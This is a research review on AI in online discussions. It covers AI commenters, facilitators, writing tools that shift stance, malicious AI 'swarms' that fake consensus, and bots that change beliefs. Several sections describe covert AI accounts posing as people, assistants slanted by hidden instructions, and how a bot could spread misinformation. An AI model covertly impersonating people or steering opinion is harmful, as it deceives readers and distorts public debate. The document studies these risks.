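### Did the students' comments become more varied?

The average similarity of the students' comments fell from 0.40 without AI to 0.30 with plain AI and 0.31 with personas. This result is more interesting than the one about replies because the researchers measured only the first 15 human comments in each thread, excluding the AI's. The students without AI wrote mostly about common themes such as football and Friendsgiving, a holiday meal with friends. Those with AI also wrote about games, films and other holidays.

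As with ArgumentBot, some of the effect may come from people answering the AI. A student who tells the AI what happened after the dog ate dinner, for example, will write a comment unlike anyone else's. But such answers made up only about 16% of the students' comments in the threads with plain AI.

Suppose that three of the first 15 comments in a thread were replies to the AI. Those 15 comments form 105 pairs, and 66 of the pairs include none of the three replies. If these 66 pairs kept the similarity of 0.40 found without AI, the other 39 would need to average about 0.13 to lower the thread's average to 0.30. That is far below the 0.225 of ordinary Reddit threads, so direct replies to the AI probably explain only part of the drop. The AI's comments may also have given other readers ideas or encouraged them to stray from the subject.

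With only three threads per condition, chance is a more serious alternative explanation. Even if all three threads without AI were more uniform than all three with plain AI, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20. If they were more uniform than all six threads with AI, chance would produce that ordering only one time in 84. That would be fairly good evidence, but the averages don't show whether every thread without AI was more uniform than every thread with it.

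Thanksgiving is also an easy subject to discuss in varied ways. Nobody has to defend a position, and a digression about films does no harm. In a debate about a new law, the same drop in similarity could mean that people had considered more arguments or that they had lost track of the question.

### AI mediators and facilitators

An earlier kind of AI tool helped people reach agreement without joining their conversation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the "Habermas Machine" with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election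 and showed the group the top statements. The members ranked these themselves and criticized the winner. The system then used their criticisms to write a revised version.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. This result was promising for AI mediation but reveals little about AI in a discussion thread, because the members sent their opinions to the mediator instead of arguing with each other. The later essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explicitly leaves managing live conversation to other systems or to people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) questions whether members of such groups had taken in each other's perspectives, since the AI may have just found wording that everyone could accept.

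In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put AI facilitators into live chats. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, and their decisions affected real donations. In the larger of two experiments, 225 groups each held one discussion without AI and two with it. One facilitator summarized what people had said. The other looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions.

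Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high, and neither made participation more equal. This time the measure of equality, the variance in the number of messages within each group, could have detected a change. Participants wrote slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present (14 per discussion instead of 15). Yet they preferred having one, and many of those who did said it made the discussion more inclusive.

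The facilitators also seem to have influenced the decisions. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues found in the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which may have made these seem more reasonable. They had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated, but it suggests that a bot can change a group's decision without arguing for a position.

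### What kind of bot helps

The choice of bot depends on what a discussion lacks. ArgumentBot is the better-tested way to bring up missing arguments. It was tried in hundreds of groups, and the moderator version worked twice. For people whose comments go unanswered, a plain AI that asks about what they wrote seems more suitable, though the evidence comes from three threads. There is little reason so far to prefer personas. Compared with plain AI, they did not make the students' comments more varied or make the students feel more heard, and they told invented stories. Their one apparent advantage, more conversation between students, is based on very few replies.

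The bots that responded to people also left a better impression than ArgumentBot, which posted without responding to what people were saying. Students felt more heard with plain AI, and participants preferred Parisi and colleagues' facilitators to having none, while ArgumentBot lowered people's sense of being represented in the second experiment. Responsiveness may be the reason, but the settings differed in other ways too. Three interruptions are much more noticeable in a ten-minute chat than in a four-day thread. But Parisi and colleagues' chats were even shorter, and their facilitators posted about four times in five minutes, so interruptions alone don't explain the difference.

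Vuk and colleagues suggest making ArgumentBot respond to earlier comments. A language model could choose the missing argument that best fits the last few messages and explain the connection. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning groups to that version or the current one, with the same topic, timing and number of messages, and checking whether people feel better represented and whether the gain in arguments remains.

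## AI writing tools behind human comments

In January 2025, Møller and colleagues compared four AI tools that help people write their own comments. Each group of five held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. In the others, every member had the same tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- The chat assistant answered questions in a window beside the thread, up to eight times per topic.
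- Conversation starters suggested ways to approach a reply, such as a question to ask, and left the wording to the user.
- The feedback tool commented on a draft and proposed improvements, up to three times per comment.
- Reply suggestions were the ready-made agreeing, neutral and disagreeing comments described earlier.

### How people used the tools

People mostly used the chat assistant for things other than writing. Of the 960 messages they sent it, 34.9% were casual questions, 24.1% were requests to check facts, and 13.0% asked for help with a reply. In these groups, 13–16% of comments shared text with the assistant's answers, compared with 16–19% for conversation starters. These percentages leave out comments in which people put the AI's ideas into their own words, so the tools may have influenced many more comments.

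The feedback tool had more effect in discussions of serious subjects. In the discussion of cats and dogs, people posted 41.7% of their drafts unchanged after reading the feedback. In the discussion of basic income, people most often revised their drafts to strengthen the argument.

Participants who were offered reply suggestions selected 1,197 of them. Of these, 48.6% agreed with the other person, 30.0% were neutral and 21.4% disagreed. Møller and colleagues suggest that people avoided disagreement more on sensitive topics, but the differences between topics could be due to chance. The choices also don't show that the tool made the threads more agreeable, because people might have agreed just as often in their own words.

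### Effects on writers and readers

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. Only the conversation starters made participation noticeably more equal.

The two middle columns of the table show differences from the groups without AI on five-point scales, with 95% intervals. "Willingness" measures how much participants agreed that AI suggestions can make them more likely to join online discussions, not how much they posted.

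| Tool | Used at least once | Willingness | Rating of replies received | Members suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 13.8% |
| Chat assistant | 94.4% | +0.38 (0.10 to 0.65) | −0.18 (−0.38 to 0.02) | 38.9% |
| Conversation starters | 71.7% | +0.02 (−0.25 to 0.29) | −0.29 (−0.49 to −0.09) | 37.7% |
| Feedback | 74.8% | −0.15 (−0.43 to 0.12) | −0.09 (−0.29 to 0.11) | 39.1% |
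| Reply suggestions | 64.3% | +0.26 (−0.01 to 0.54) | +0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) | 43.6% |

Readers were less enthusiastic than writers. People in groups with conversation starters or the chat assistant rated other members' comments as less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did. "Dislike" reactions rose with every tool. "Love" reactions also rose with reply suggestions, though "love" was the platform's default reaction.

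The readers in this experiment also used the tools. Nobody told them which comments involved AI, but each had just watched a demonstration of an AI tool and could guess that the others had it too. That knowledge alone could explain much of the suspicion, and it may also have lowered the quality ratings. Researchers would need to show the same comments to people who knew nothing about the tools to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the comments themselves.

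### Did AI make later human comments worse?

Møller and colleagues also claim that once AI enters a thread, the later conversation gets worse, "even among users not using the AI themselves". They kept this claim in the abstract of the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026.

The evidence that the tools worsened the comments people wrote unaided is weak, because it rests on participants' ratings of all the replies they received, including AI-assisted ones. If three in ten replies drew on a conversation starter, and readers rated those replies one point lower than the rest, the average would fall by 0.3 even if the comments people wrote unaided did not change. The drop in the table is about that size. The text of the study describes the ratings as significantly lower with every tool except reply suggestions, but once the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, employment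 and party, only conversation starters had a clear effect.

The researchers could look for a spillover in their existing data by comparing unaided comments in the AI groups with comments in the groups without AI, but people who ignored a tool may differ from those who used it. A much better test would be to give the tool to two randomly chosen members of each group and have outsiders rate the other three members' comments.

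### Why other tools improved discussion

In the gun-law chats of October 2022, described earlier, Argyle and colleagues found that AI suggestions made people feel more understood and respected. This seems to contradict the later experiment, but the two studies differed. The earlier tool reworded messages people had already decided to send, whereas the later experiment's conversation starters and reply suggestions gave them something to say. In the earlier chats, only one partner had the tool, so the other judged the conversation without using it. The researchers also asked about respect, which a politer message can improve without being more informative.

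Of the four tools in Møller and colleagues' study, the feedback tool is the most similar to the earlier tool, because both worked on a person's own draft. It had no clear effect on the ratings of replies, and participants felt they shared values with 42.5% of fellow members, compared with 33.9% without AI. This is only weak evidence that tools do less harm when people first write something themselves, but it is consistent with the earlier result.

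AI can also help writers by changing what they read. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-generated summaries in simulated social media discussions. Users wrote better comments but engaged less, which is almost the opposite of the chat assistant's effect.

### How AI changes the way a writer comes across

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, recruited writers and a separate group of readers, who were not told that AI was involved. In the main study, 1,501 writers, all UK adults, each gave their opinion on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points, and as a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the writer's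 paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and chose which paragraph they preferred.

Writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points higher for informativeness on a 100-point scale and 9.5 points higher for clarity. But in Møller and colleagues' groups, informativeness fell with two of the tools. Suspicion of AI may explain part of this difference. The setting may also matter, because a generic comment could read well alone but become tiresome in a thread full of similar ones, and Röttger and colleagues' readers did not see such threads.

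The AI also changed the opinions that readers attributed to the writers. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortion was smaller when the model received more input from the writer. Across 20 traits rated on the 100-point scale, it averaged 10.5 points when the model received only the writer's numerical rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

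Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not clearly help either. The added extremity fell by 55% when the model generated several paragraphs and a second program, trained on the readers' ratings, picked the one closest to the writer's stance. However, writers then preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, so a company that wants people to use its writing tool has little incentive to adopt this method.

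Röttger and colleagues then tested how persuasive the paragraphs were on 7,996 new readers. AI paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the stance of the text than human ones did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and there was none where it had changed them least. This doesn't establish that the distortion itself persuades people, because the largest changes tended to occur where the original paragraph was weak and therefore easy to improve on.

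### How rewriting shifts the stance of a post

AI writing tools shift the average opinion expressed in a discussion only if they favor one side. If they make supporters and opponents of a policy sound more extreme by the same amount, the two sides move apart but the average stays the same. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for bias toward one side in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*.

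They illustrate it with an imagined post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user clicks a button to improve it, and the model returns a version that urges readers to "embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning and revolutionize education". The new version keeps the topic and the position but drops "might be", turning a cautious remark into a call to action. LinkedIn offered a button like this for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026.

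The researchers had nine language models draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, including gun control, abortion and nuclear energy, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software then scored each original and new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). They measured bias as the new score minus the old one, averaged over posts from both sides. When Google's Gemma 3 improved Twitter posts, they became more favorable on average on every topic except atheism, where they became less favorable. The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

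The scores measure opinion only indirectly, by how closely a text resembles known posts for and against a topic. Those posts may differ in tone as well as position. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem friendlier and more optimistic. If posts against feminism are usually angrier than posts for it, removing the anger would raise the score even if the writer's position stayed the same. Tone could also explain the result for atheism, since many posts against it are presumably warm expressions of faith. But tone probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the scores moved in the expected directions when the researchers told the models to take a particular ideological view. Human readers would still have to confirm that the rewritten posts express a different opinion.

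Platforms can also bias an AI tool through the instructions they give it. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated Grok's "Explain this post" button on X and applied it to 78 old posts on abortion, half of them pro-life and half pro-choice. Most of Grok's statements about pro-life posts supported the post's view, compared with 35% of its statements about pro-choice posts. When the researchers removed an instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", they no longer found a clear bias.

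### From single posts to a group's opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard mathematical model of social influence to estimate what such edits could do to a whole network. Each person starts with an original opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions seen

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give to their original opinion. The average counts some contacts more than others, depending on their influence. With AI in between, people see rewritten opinions instead of the real ones. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into

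m × x + (1 − m) × ν

where ν is the position towards which the AI pulls every post and m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that survives.

Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, λ is 0.3, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7. Rewriting everyone's posts once moves the average post from 0.40 to 0.43, a bias of 0.03. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.421. They write new posts from that position, the AI pushes those up as well, and the next average is 0.434. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average eventually settles 

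(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the original bias away from where it would have been without AI. In this example the factor is about 1.9, so the group ends up at 0.457. The AI never makes a larger edit than it did in the first round, but people keep passing its earlier edits on to each other.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with edits modeled on Gemma's. When 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the AI's initial bias, which may be small. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 requires λ to be about 0.1 or lower, meaning that people give at least nine times as much weight to what they read as to their original opinion, which few people are likely to do on abortion.

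No people took part in the simulations, so the results show what would happen if the model's assumptions held. One assumption is that readers take a rewritten post at face value, though someone who recognizes AI writing may discount the enthusiasm. The model also leaves out the tool's possible influence on its user's own opinion, which could make the effect larger.

### Do writers' own views move?

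For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, a third had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text saying social media is good, and a third had one that suggested text saying it is bad. The suggestions appeared whenever the writer paused, and hidden instructions kept them on the assigned side even when the writer was arguing the opposite.

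In any given sentence, people with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people without one. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its text and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions, so they had not simply let it write for them. People who finished quickly followed the assistant more, but it also influenced those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

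The participants' own views changed less than their writing did. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The standardized effects on views were 0.22 for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect of about 0.5 on what people wrote. Researchers who infer opinions from AI-assisted posts could therefore badly overestimate how many people have changed their minds.

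Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably disagreed with the assistant, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those who probably agreed with it. The groups are approximate because the researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had influenced some of the answers.

A larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. On a five-point scale, those who saw biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions supported than those who did not. The shift also occurred in people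 who accepted none of the suggestions.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes the effect to people writing the biased views themselves, which can lead them to adopt those views. It also reports that the suggestions had more influence than prewritten arguments shown to people, which supports this explanation. But people who accepted no suggestions were influenced too, without writing the AI's words, so reading a suggestion while forming an opinion must also have some effect. They may have borrowed the AI's arguments without its wording, or the suggestion may have interrupted a different line of thought.

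Naaman told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*) that his team warned people about the bias both before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped". Warnings did reduce persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, perhaps because people were told that the AI favored their political opponents.

The results also contrast with the eight weeks of covert persuasion tested by Velez and colleagues, which barely moved opinions. One reason may be that people in the writing experiments were working out a position on the same question they were about to answer. Jakesch and colleagues also measured participants' views in the same session and did not ask them again weeks later, so the shift may have faded.

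Both writing experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. The models Tsirtsis and colleagues studied had instructions to preserve the writer's meaning, and their biases were unintended. An ordinary tool that polishes a finished draft also gives its user less to react to than one that suggests an argument whenever the user pauses. Researchers could test whether such tools change their users' opinions by randomly assigning people to post with or without one for several weeks, then asking for their views some time after they had stopped using it.

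## Several artificial voices at once and the pressure to agree

When everyone else in a discussion agrees, a newcomer has two reasons to agree too. The others may know something the newcomer doesn't, so their agreement counts as evidence. Disagreeing with a unanimous group is also uncomfortable, even for someone who is sure the group is wrong. Psychologists call the first effect informational influence and the second normative influence.

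Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, distinguish conversion, a change of belief, from compliance, which is only going along with others. Good information can convert people, while discomfort about disagreeing more often makes them comply, and they may go back to their old opinion once they leave the group. Carlson and Settle, in *Political Chameleons*, treat conformity in political conversation as a form of self-censorship, in which people hide an opinion they still hold.

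### Why five accounts can count for more than one

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes that each commenter has checked it separately and is right 60% of the time. One commenter who confirms the claim raises the reader's estimate to 60%. Five who confirm it raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. This reasoning is sound for five separate people, but if one operator runs all five accounts, they provide at most the evidence of a single source, and the reader's estimate should be no higher than 60%.

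Several accounts can also make disagreeing unpleasant, because a person who disagrees with five others expects five objections. An operator can produce both effects with the same comments.

In *The More, The Stronger* (2025), people discussed two paintings with either one AI agent or five, and the five agents changed opinions significantly more. Five agents presumably also made more points than one, so the result may partly reflect the amount of argument. People also have less at stake in their opinion of a painting than in their politics.

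Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 participants simulated discussion threads and found that displaying the percentage of commenters who agreed increased conformity to the majority, beyond the effect of reading the comments. On a platform that displays this percentage, a chatbot operator could change it just by adding accounts.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants guessed whether each partner was a person or an AI and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were reluctant to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, but less so when it was close to what the group already used. AI agents had more influence when they agreed with each other from the start and kept to the same wording. Someone who runs several AI accounts can make them do both, and can avoid people's reluctance by hiding that the accounts are AI.

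### The swarm argument

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, argues that covert accounts could soon work together in this way. It defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that coordinate with each other, join communities and adapt to how people there behave. Language models already make propaganda cheap to produce without making it less credible, and people sometimes rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. Agents that can also plan and coordinate would need little supervision.

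The main danger is false consensus. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the illusion of wide agreement can shift both opinions and norms. A swarm would therefore need only enough accounts that seem to belong to separate people, not a brilliant argument. If those who disagree then fall silent, the people still talking will agree more than before, making the false consensus partly real.

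The article is an argument about what such systems could do, and its authors write that the ultimate impact of swarms is "not predetermined". Its strongest claim is that AI can supply the accounts, since researchers in the Zurich experiment ran dozens of them on Reddit. It is less certain that the accounts would look independent, because comments from a single model were so similar in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations, even with personas. This similarity could expose a swarm, and one defense described in the summary is to look for statistically unlikely agreement.

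The hardest step to establish is that apparent agreement changes readers' opinions. This effect probably depends on the size of the discussion, because ten covert accounts can dominate a thread of 15 comments but would go unnoticed in one of 2,000. It also depends on whether readers care what the group thinks of them. Three recent experiments each test part of this step.

### Three AI coworkers in a group chat

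Dolan's *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (2026) reported in October on two experiments that Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), the participants were 360 Americans. Each imagined having just joined a company, where three coworkers invited them to an informal chat. One coworker raised a subject, gave an opinion and asked what the newcomer thought.

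Participants knew from the start that their coworkers were AI agents. In some chats all three agents consistently took liberal positions, and in others all three consistently took conservative ones. The topics were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools. Each conversation lasted five rounds. GPT-5.2 then scored the position the participant had stated in the exchange from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

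| | Liberal chat | Conservative chat | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.56 | +0.21 | 0.77 |
| Second experiment, adjusted for participants' own ideology | −0.38 | +0.12 | 0.50 |

In the second experiment, participants' own ideology explained 22% of the variation in their stated positions, and the type of chat explained 4%. These percentages are squared correlations, so they exaggerate the difference between the two influences. The correlations are about 0.47 and 0.20, so ideology mattered a little over twice as much as the type of chat.

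The experiments show a change only in stated opinions. The reported results include no private ratings from after the chat, so they don't show whether anyone's private opinion changed. The coworkers' arguments may have persuaded some participants, while others may have softened their answers to get along.

The setup may also explain the results. AI coworkers cannot hold a grudge, and the job was imaginary, so disagreeing had no real consequences. Participants may have been polite to the machines out of habit, or acted the part of a new employee who wants to fit in. Someone acting that part would have given similar answers without feeling any pressure.

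The scoring could also have inflated the gap. A model may score a vague reply, such as "I can see why people worry about that", as more conservative when it appears among conservative messages than among liberal ones. Mitsui and Kawamura could check this by having the model score the participants' messages with the coworkers' messages removed. To separate compliance from conversion, they would need to ask participants for their opinions in private, right after the chat and again some weeks later.

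The results also apply better to small groups than to public threads. Dolan points out that silence is noticeable in a family or workplace chat, while a user of a large platform can scroll past an argument without anyone knowing. In public, the same discomfort may lead people to say nothing.

### Awards from bots on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of influence, testing whether a friendly gesture from an account changes how the recipient behaves and whether that change spreads to other people. Earlier research had suggested that bots with little influence on any one person can still have a large effect through persistence, good placement and numbers.

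Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 Reddit communities on subjects such as personal finance, books and science. They randomly assigned each to one of nine conditions. In eight, the writer received a private message and a one-dollar award that appeared as a public badge. The message came either from what appeared to be a person ("Hi, Reddit stranger") or from a bot that identified itself as one ("I'm a bot, beep boop"). It praised the writer's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. In the ninth condition, the writer received no award.

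People noticed who had written to them, since they thanked the apparent person significantly more often than the bot. But over the next 12 hours, no type of award made recipients post more than users who received none. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to backfire, as recipients wrote fewer, shorter and less positive contributions. Users whom the apparent person had praised for moral integrity received more votes on what they wrote next.

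These exceptions are probably due to chance. Oda and colleagues compared eight types of award with no award on nine measures of activity, tone, language and impact, which makes 72 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3.6 of them would look significant even if awards did nothing, and the study found four. They had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected results because so few effects appeared. They acknowledge that the effect of moral praise disappears under a stricter test.

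An earlier Reddit experiment, with about three times as many people per condition, did find that awards increased activity. Those awards were anonymous and were given before Reddit rebuilt its award system, so either factor could explain why the results differ. Activity on Reddit also comes in bursts, which makes a small effect hard to detect with about 270 observations per condition.

The experiment is relevant to the swarm argument because it shows that one low-effort signal from one account has little effect. It did not test false consensus, because each user heard from a single account, nobody argued for an opinion, and the researchers did not measure opinions. The researchers had considered adding a public comment by GPT-4 to each award, but found it extremely difficult to get comments that were varied, specific and believable. The Zurich researchers, who picked the best of 16 drafts,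 apparently had less difficulty.

Like the Zurich team, the researchers did not ask for consent and used automated accounts that appeared to be people. Their university approved the study, and they avoided sensitive subjects. Reddit hid two of the accounts from other users after six months, while the rest continued without disruption.

### One accurate bot in a network

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly. They ran a pre-registered experiment (one with hypotheses recorded in advance) with 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. Participants joined live, three-round sessions of 10 to 28 people.

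In every round, participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about overpopulation, immigration, fuel or inflation, and explained why. Two of the three statements were false. Participants then read three responses and could change their rating. Other participants wrote all three responses in the condition without AI, while a bot wrote one of the three in the condition with AI. Finally, participants saw six responses and chose three of the writers to follow, whose responses they then saw in the next round.

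The researchers told the bot, based on GPT-4o-mini, whether each statement was true. A separate program predicted which news sources and style of argument would suit the participant. The bot then searched more than 70,000 articles from ten outlets across the political spectrum, summarized what it found and rewrote the summary in the predicted style. The consent form warned participants that they might meet a bot.

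| | With a bot | Without a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average move towards the truth (five-point scale) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average inaccuracy of the people followed (0 = most accurate, 4 = least) | 1.55 | 2.02 |
| Said they had interacted with a bot | 51% | 22% |

The bot moved beliefs towards the truth by 0.25 points more than other participants' responses did, a standardized effect of about 0.5. The effect is large enough to remain after allowing for influence between people in the same session. It held for true and false statements and in different demographic groups. The experiment does not show whether personalization helped, because no group received an accurate message without personalization. It also does not show how long the new beliefs lasted.

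### Did people choose more accurate company?

Proma and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people sought out the bot and then other people who agreed with it. They report that 70.2% of participants followed the bot at least once. Of those, 54.4% followed it in all three rounds, so about 38% of all participants did so and about 32% followed it in one or two rounds. On average, participants therefore followed the bot in between 49% and 60% of rounds, compared with 50% if they had chosen three of the six writers at random. The bot was at best modestly more popular than an average participant, though many people who chose it stayed with it.

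The gap of 0.47 points in the accuracy of the people they followed looks like stronger evidence, but the groups are hard to compare because of how it was measured. To avoid counting the bot's own accuracy, the researchers left out the most accurate of the three members each participant chose to follow. That was the bot if the participant followed it, and otherwise a person. Suppose the people available score 1, 2 and 3, where lower is better. Someone without a bot who follows all three loses the best one and gets an average of 2.5. Someone who follows the bot and two typical people loses only the bot and gets an average of 2, although they chose no better.

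In this example, the rule creates a difference of half a point whenever a participant follows the bot. Participants did so in roughly half of the rounds or slightly more, so the rule alone could produce a gap of 0.24 to 0.30 points. Every participant in the AI condition also had a bot, so the other people they could follow had moved closer to the truth too. If participants saw each other's updated ratings, that could add as much as another 0.25 points. Together, these two effects could explain the whole gap.

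The researchers report that people in both conditions tended to seek out accurate participants, and that this tendency was stronger in the condition with a bot. The clearest test would compare the writers each participant chose with those they were offered and turned down. Until that comparison is made, the effect on whom people choose remains uncertain, though the effect on beliefs is well supported.

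### How the same influence can spread errors

The participants did not know which statements were true. They saw a confident message that cited news articles and suited their tastes. The message was accurate because the researchers had given the bot the right answer. An operator could give a similar bot the wrong answer and have it search the same articles for apparent support. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot with the same structure could plausibly amplify misinformation.

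True claims may have some advantage, because a bot defending a false one has less good evidence to cite and other people can point out its mistakes. In the experiment, every participant with a bot also read two human responses. A swarm of bots could remove much of that protection by writing all three responses. People who then followed the misleading accounts would see more of their posts in the next round, and anyone the accounts convinced would repeat the error as a real person who seemed to have reached that view independently. Accurate bots would benefit from the same process.

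### Have real covert networks moved opinion?

There is little evidence so far that they have. The Zurich experiment tested single replies, not false consensus.

The best evidence on a large covert network predates modern chatbots. During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2023) combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 US Twitter users with data on the posts in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

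Christopher Bail and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They studied 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users over a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with the agency's accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behavior.

These findings show that a covert network can be large and active without measurably changing the people it reaches, partly because it often reaches people who already agree with it. They are less informative about swarms, because people wrote much of the Russian material and could not hold thousands of individual conversations at once or tailor every reply. Both studies were also observational and could have missed small effects or indirect influence, for example through journalists who quoted the accounts as ordinary Americans.

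## Private chats with a chatbot and what people then say to others

AI can influence a thread without posting in it, because people may discuss the subject with a chatbot first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in September 2026, about 5.75% of which touched on politics, public policy or social issues. The figure doesn't measure how many of those users later posted about the subject.

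### Chatbots that oppose, reinforce or balance

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student discussed the question with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 for five to ten rounds. One version disagreed with whatever the student said, one agreed, and a balanced one gave an argument for each side.

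The students then discussed the same question by text with someone the website called "a real person". This was a research assistant following a script, who disagreed with every student at first and gradually moved towards a consensus.

| | Balanced | Opposing | Reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| Changed their stance after the chatbot | 31% | 59% | 33% |
| Later replies that expressed agreement | 39% | 31% | 49% |
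| Later replies that expressed disagreement | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

The opposing chatbot changed the most stances, but the estimate of its lead over the balanced chatbot is very imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 53 percentage points. A single test across all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, so if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time.

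Even in the reinforcing group, where the chatbot agreed with everything students said, 33% gave a different stance afterwards. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change, and some students may not have had a settled view on such an abstract question. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much of the 59% was persuasion.

In the later discussion, students who had chatted with the reinforcing chatbot agreed with the assistant more often than those who had chatted with the opposing one. Song and colleagues suggest these students picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. But the analysis treated the 502 replies as independent, even though each student wrote about six of them and some people express agreement more often than others. If the intraclass correlation among one student's replies were just 0.1, the 502 replies would be equivalent to about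 334 independent ones, and the difference would narrowly miss the paper's threshold for significance.

The assistant, who hosted every session over Zoom, may also have influenced the result. Students shared their screens, so the assistant could easily have noticed which chatbot each student had. According to the paper, however, the assistant had no access to the chatbot conversations and did not know the hypotheses.

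Students' views of the assistant also differed between groups, even though its arguments came from the same script. Among students with a good impression of it, 13 of 19 in the opposing group mentioned the quality of its reasoning, while 19 of 32 in the other two groups mentioned its personality, such as being friendly or patient. This difference is worth following up, but the numbers are small and come from open-ended comments.

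The study provides some evidence that arguing with a chatbot makes people reconsider an abstract question, but it is too small to establish that a chatbot's manner carries over into later conversations.

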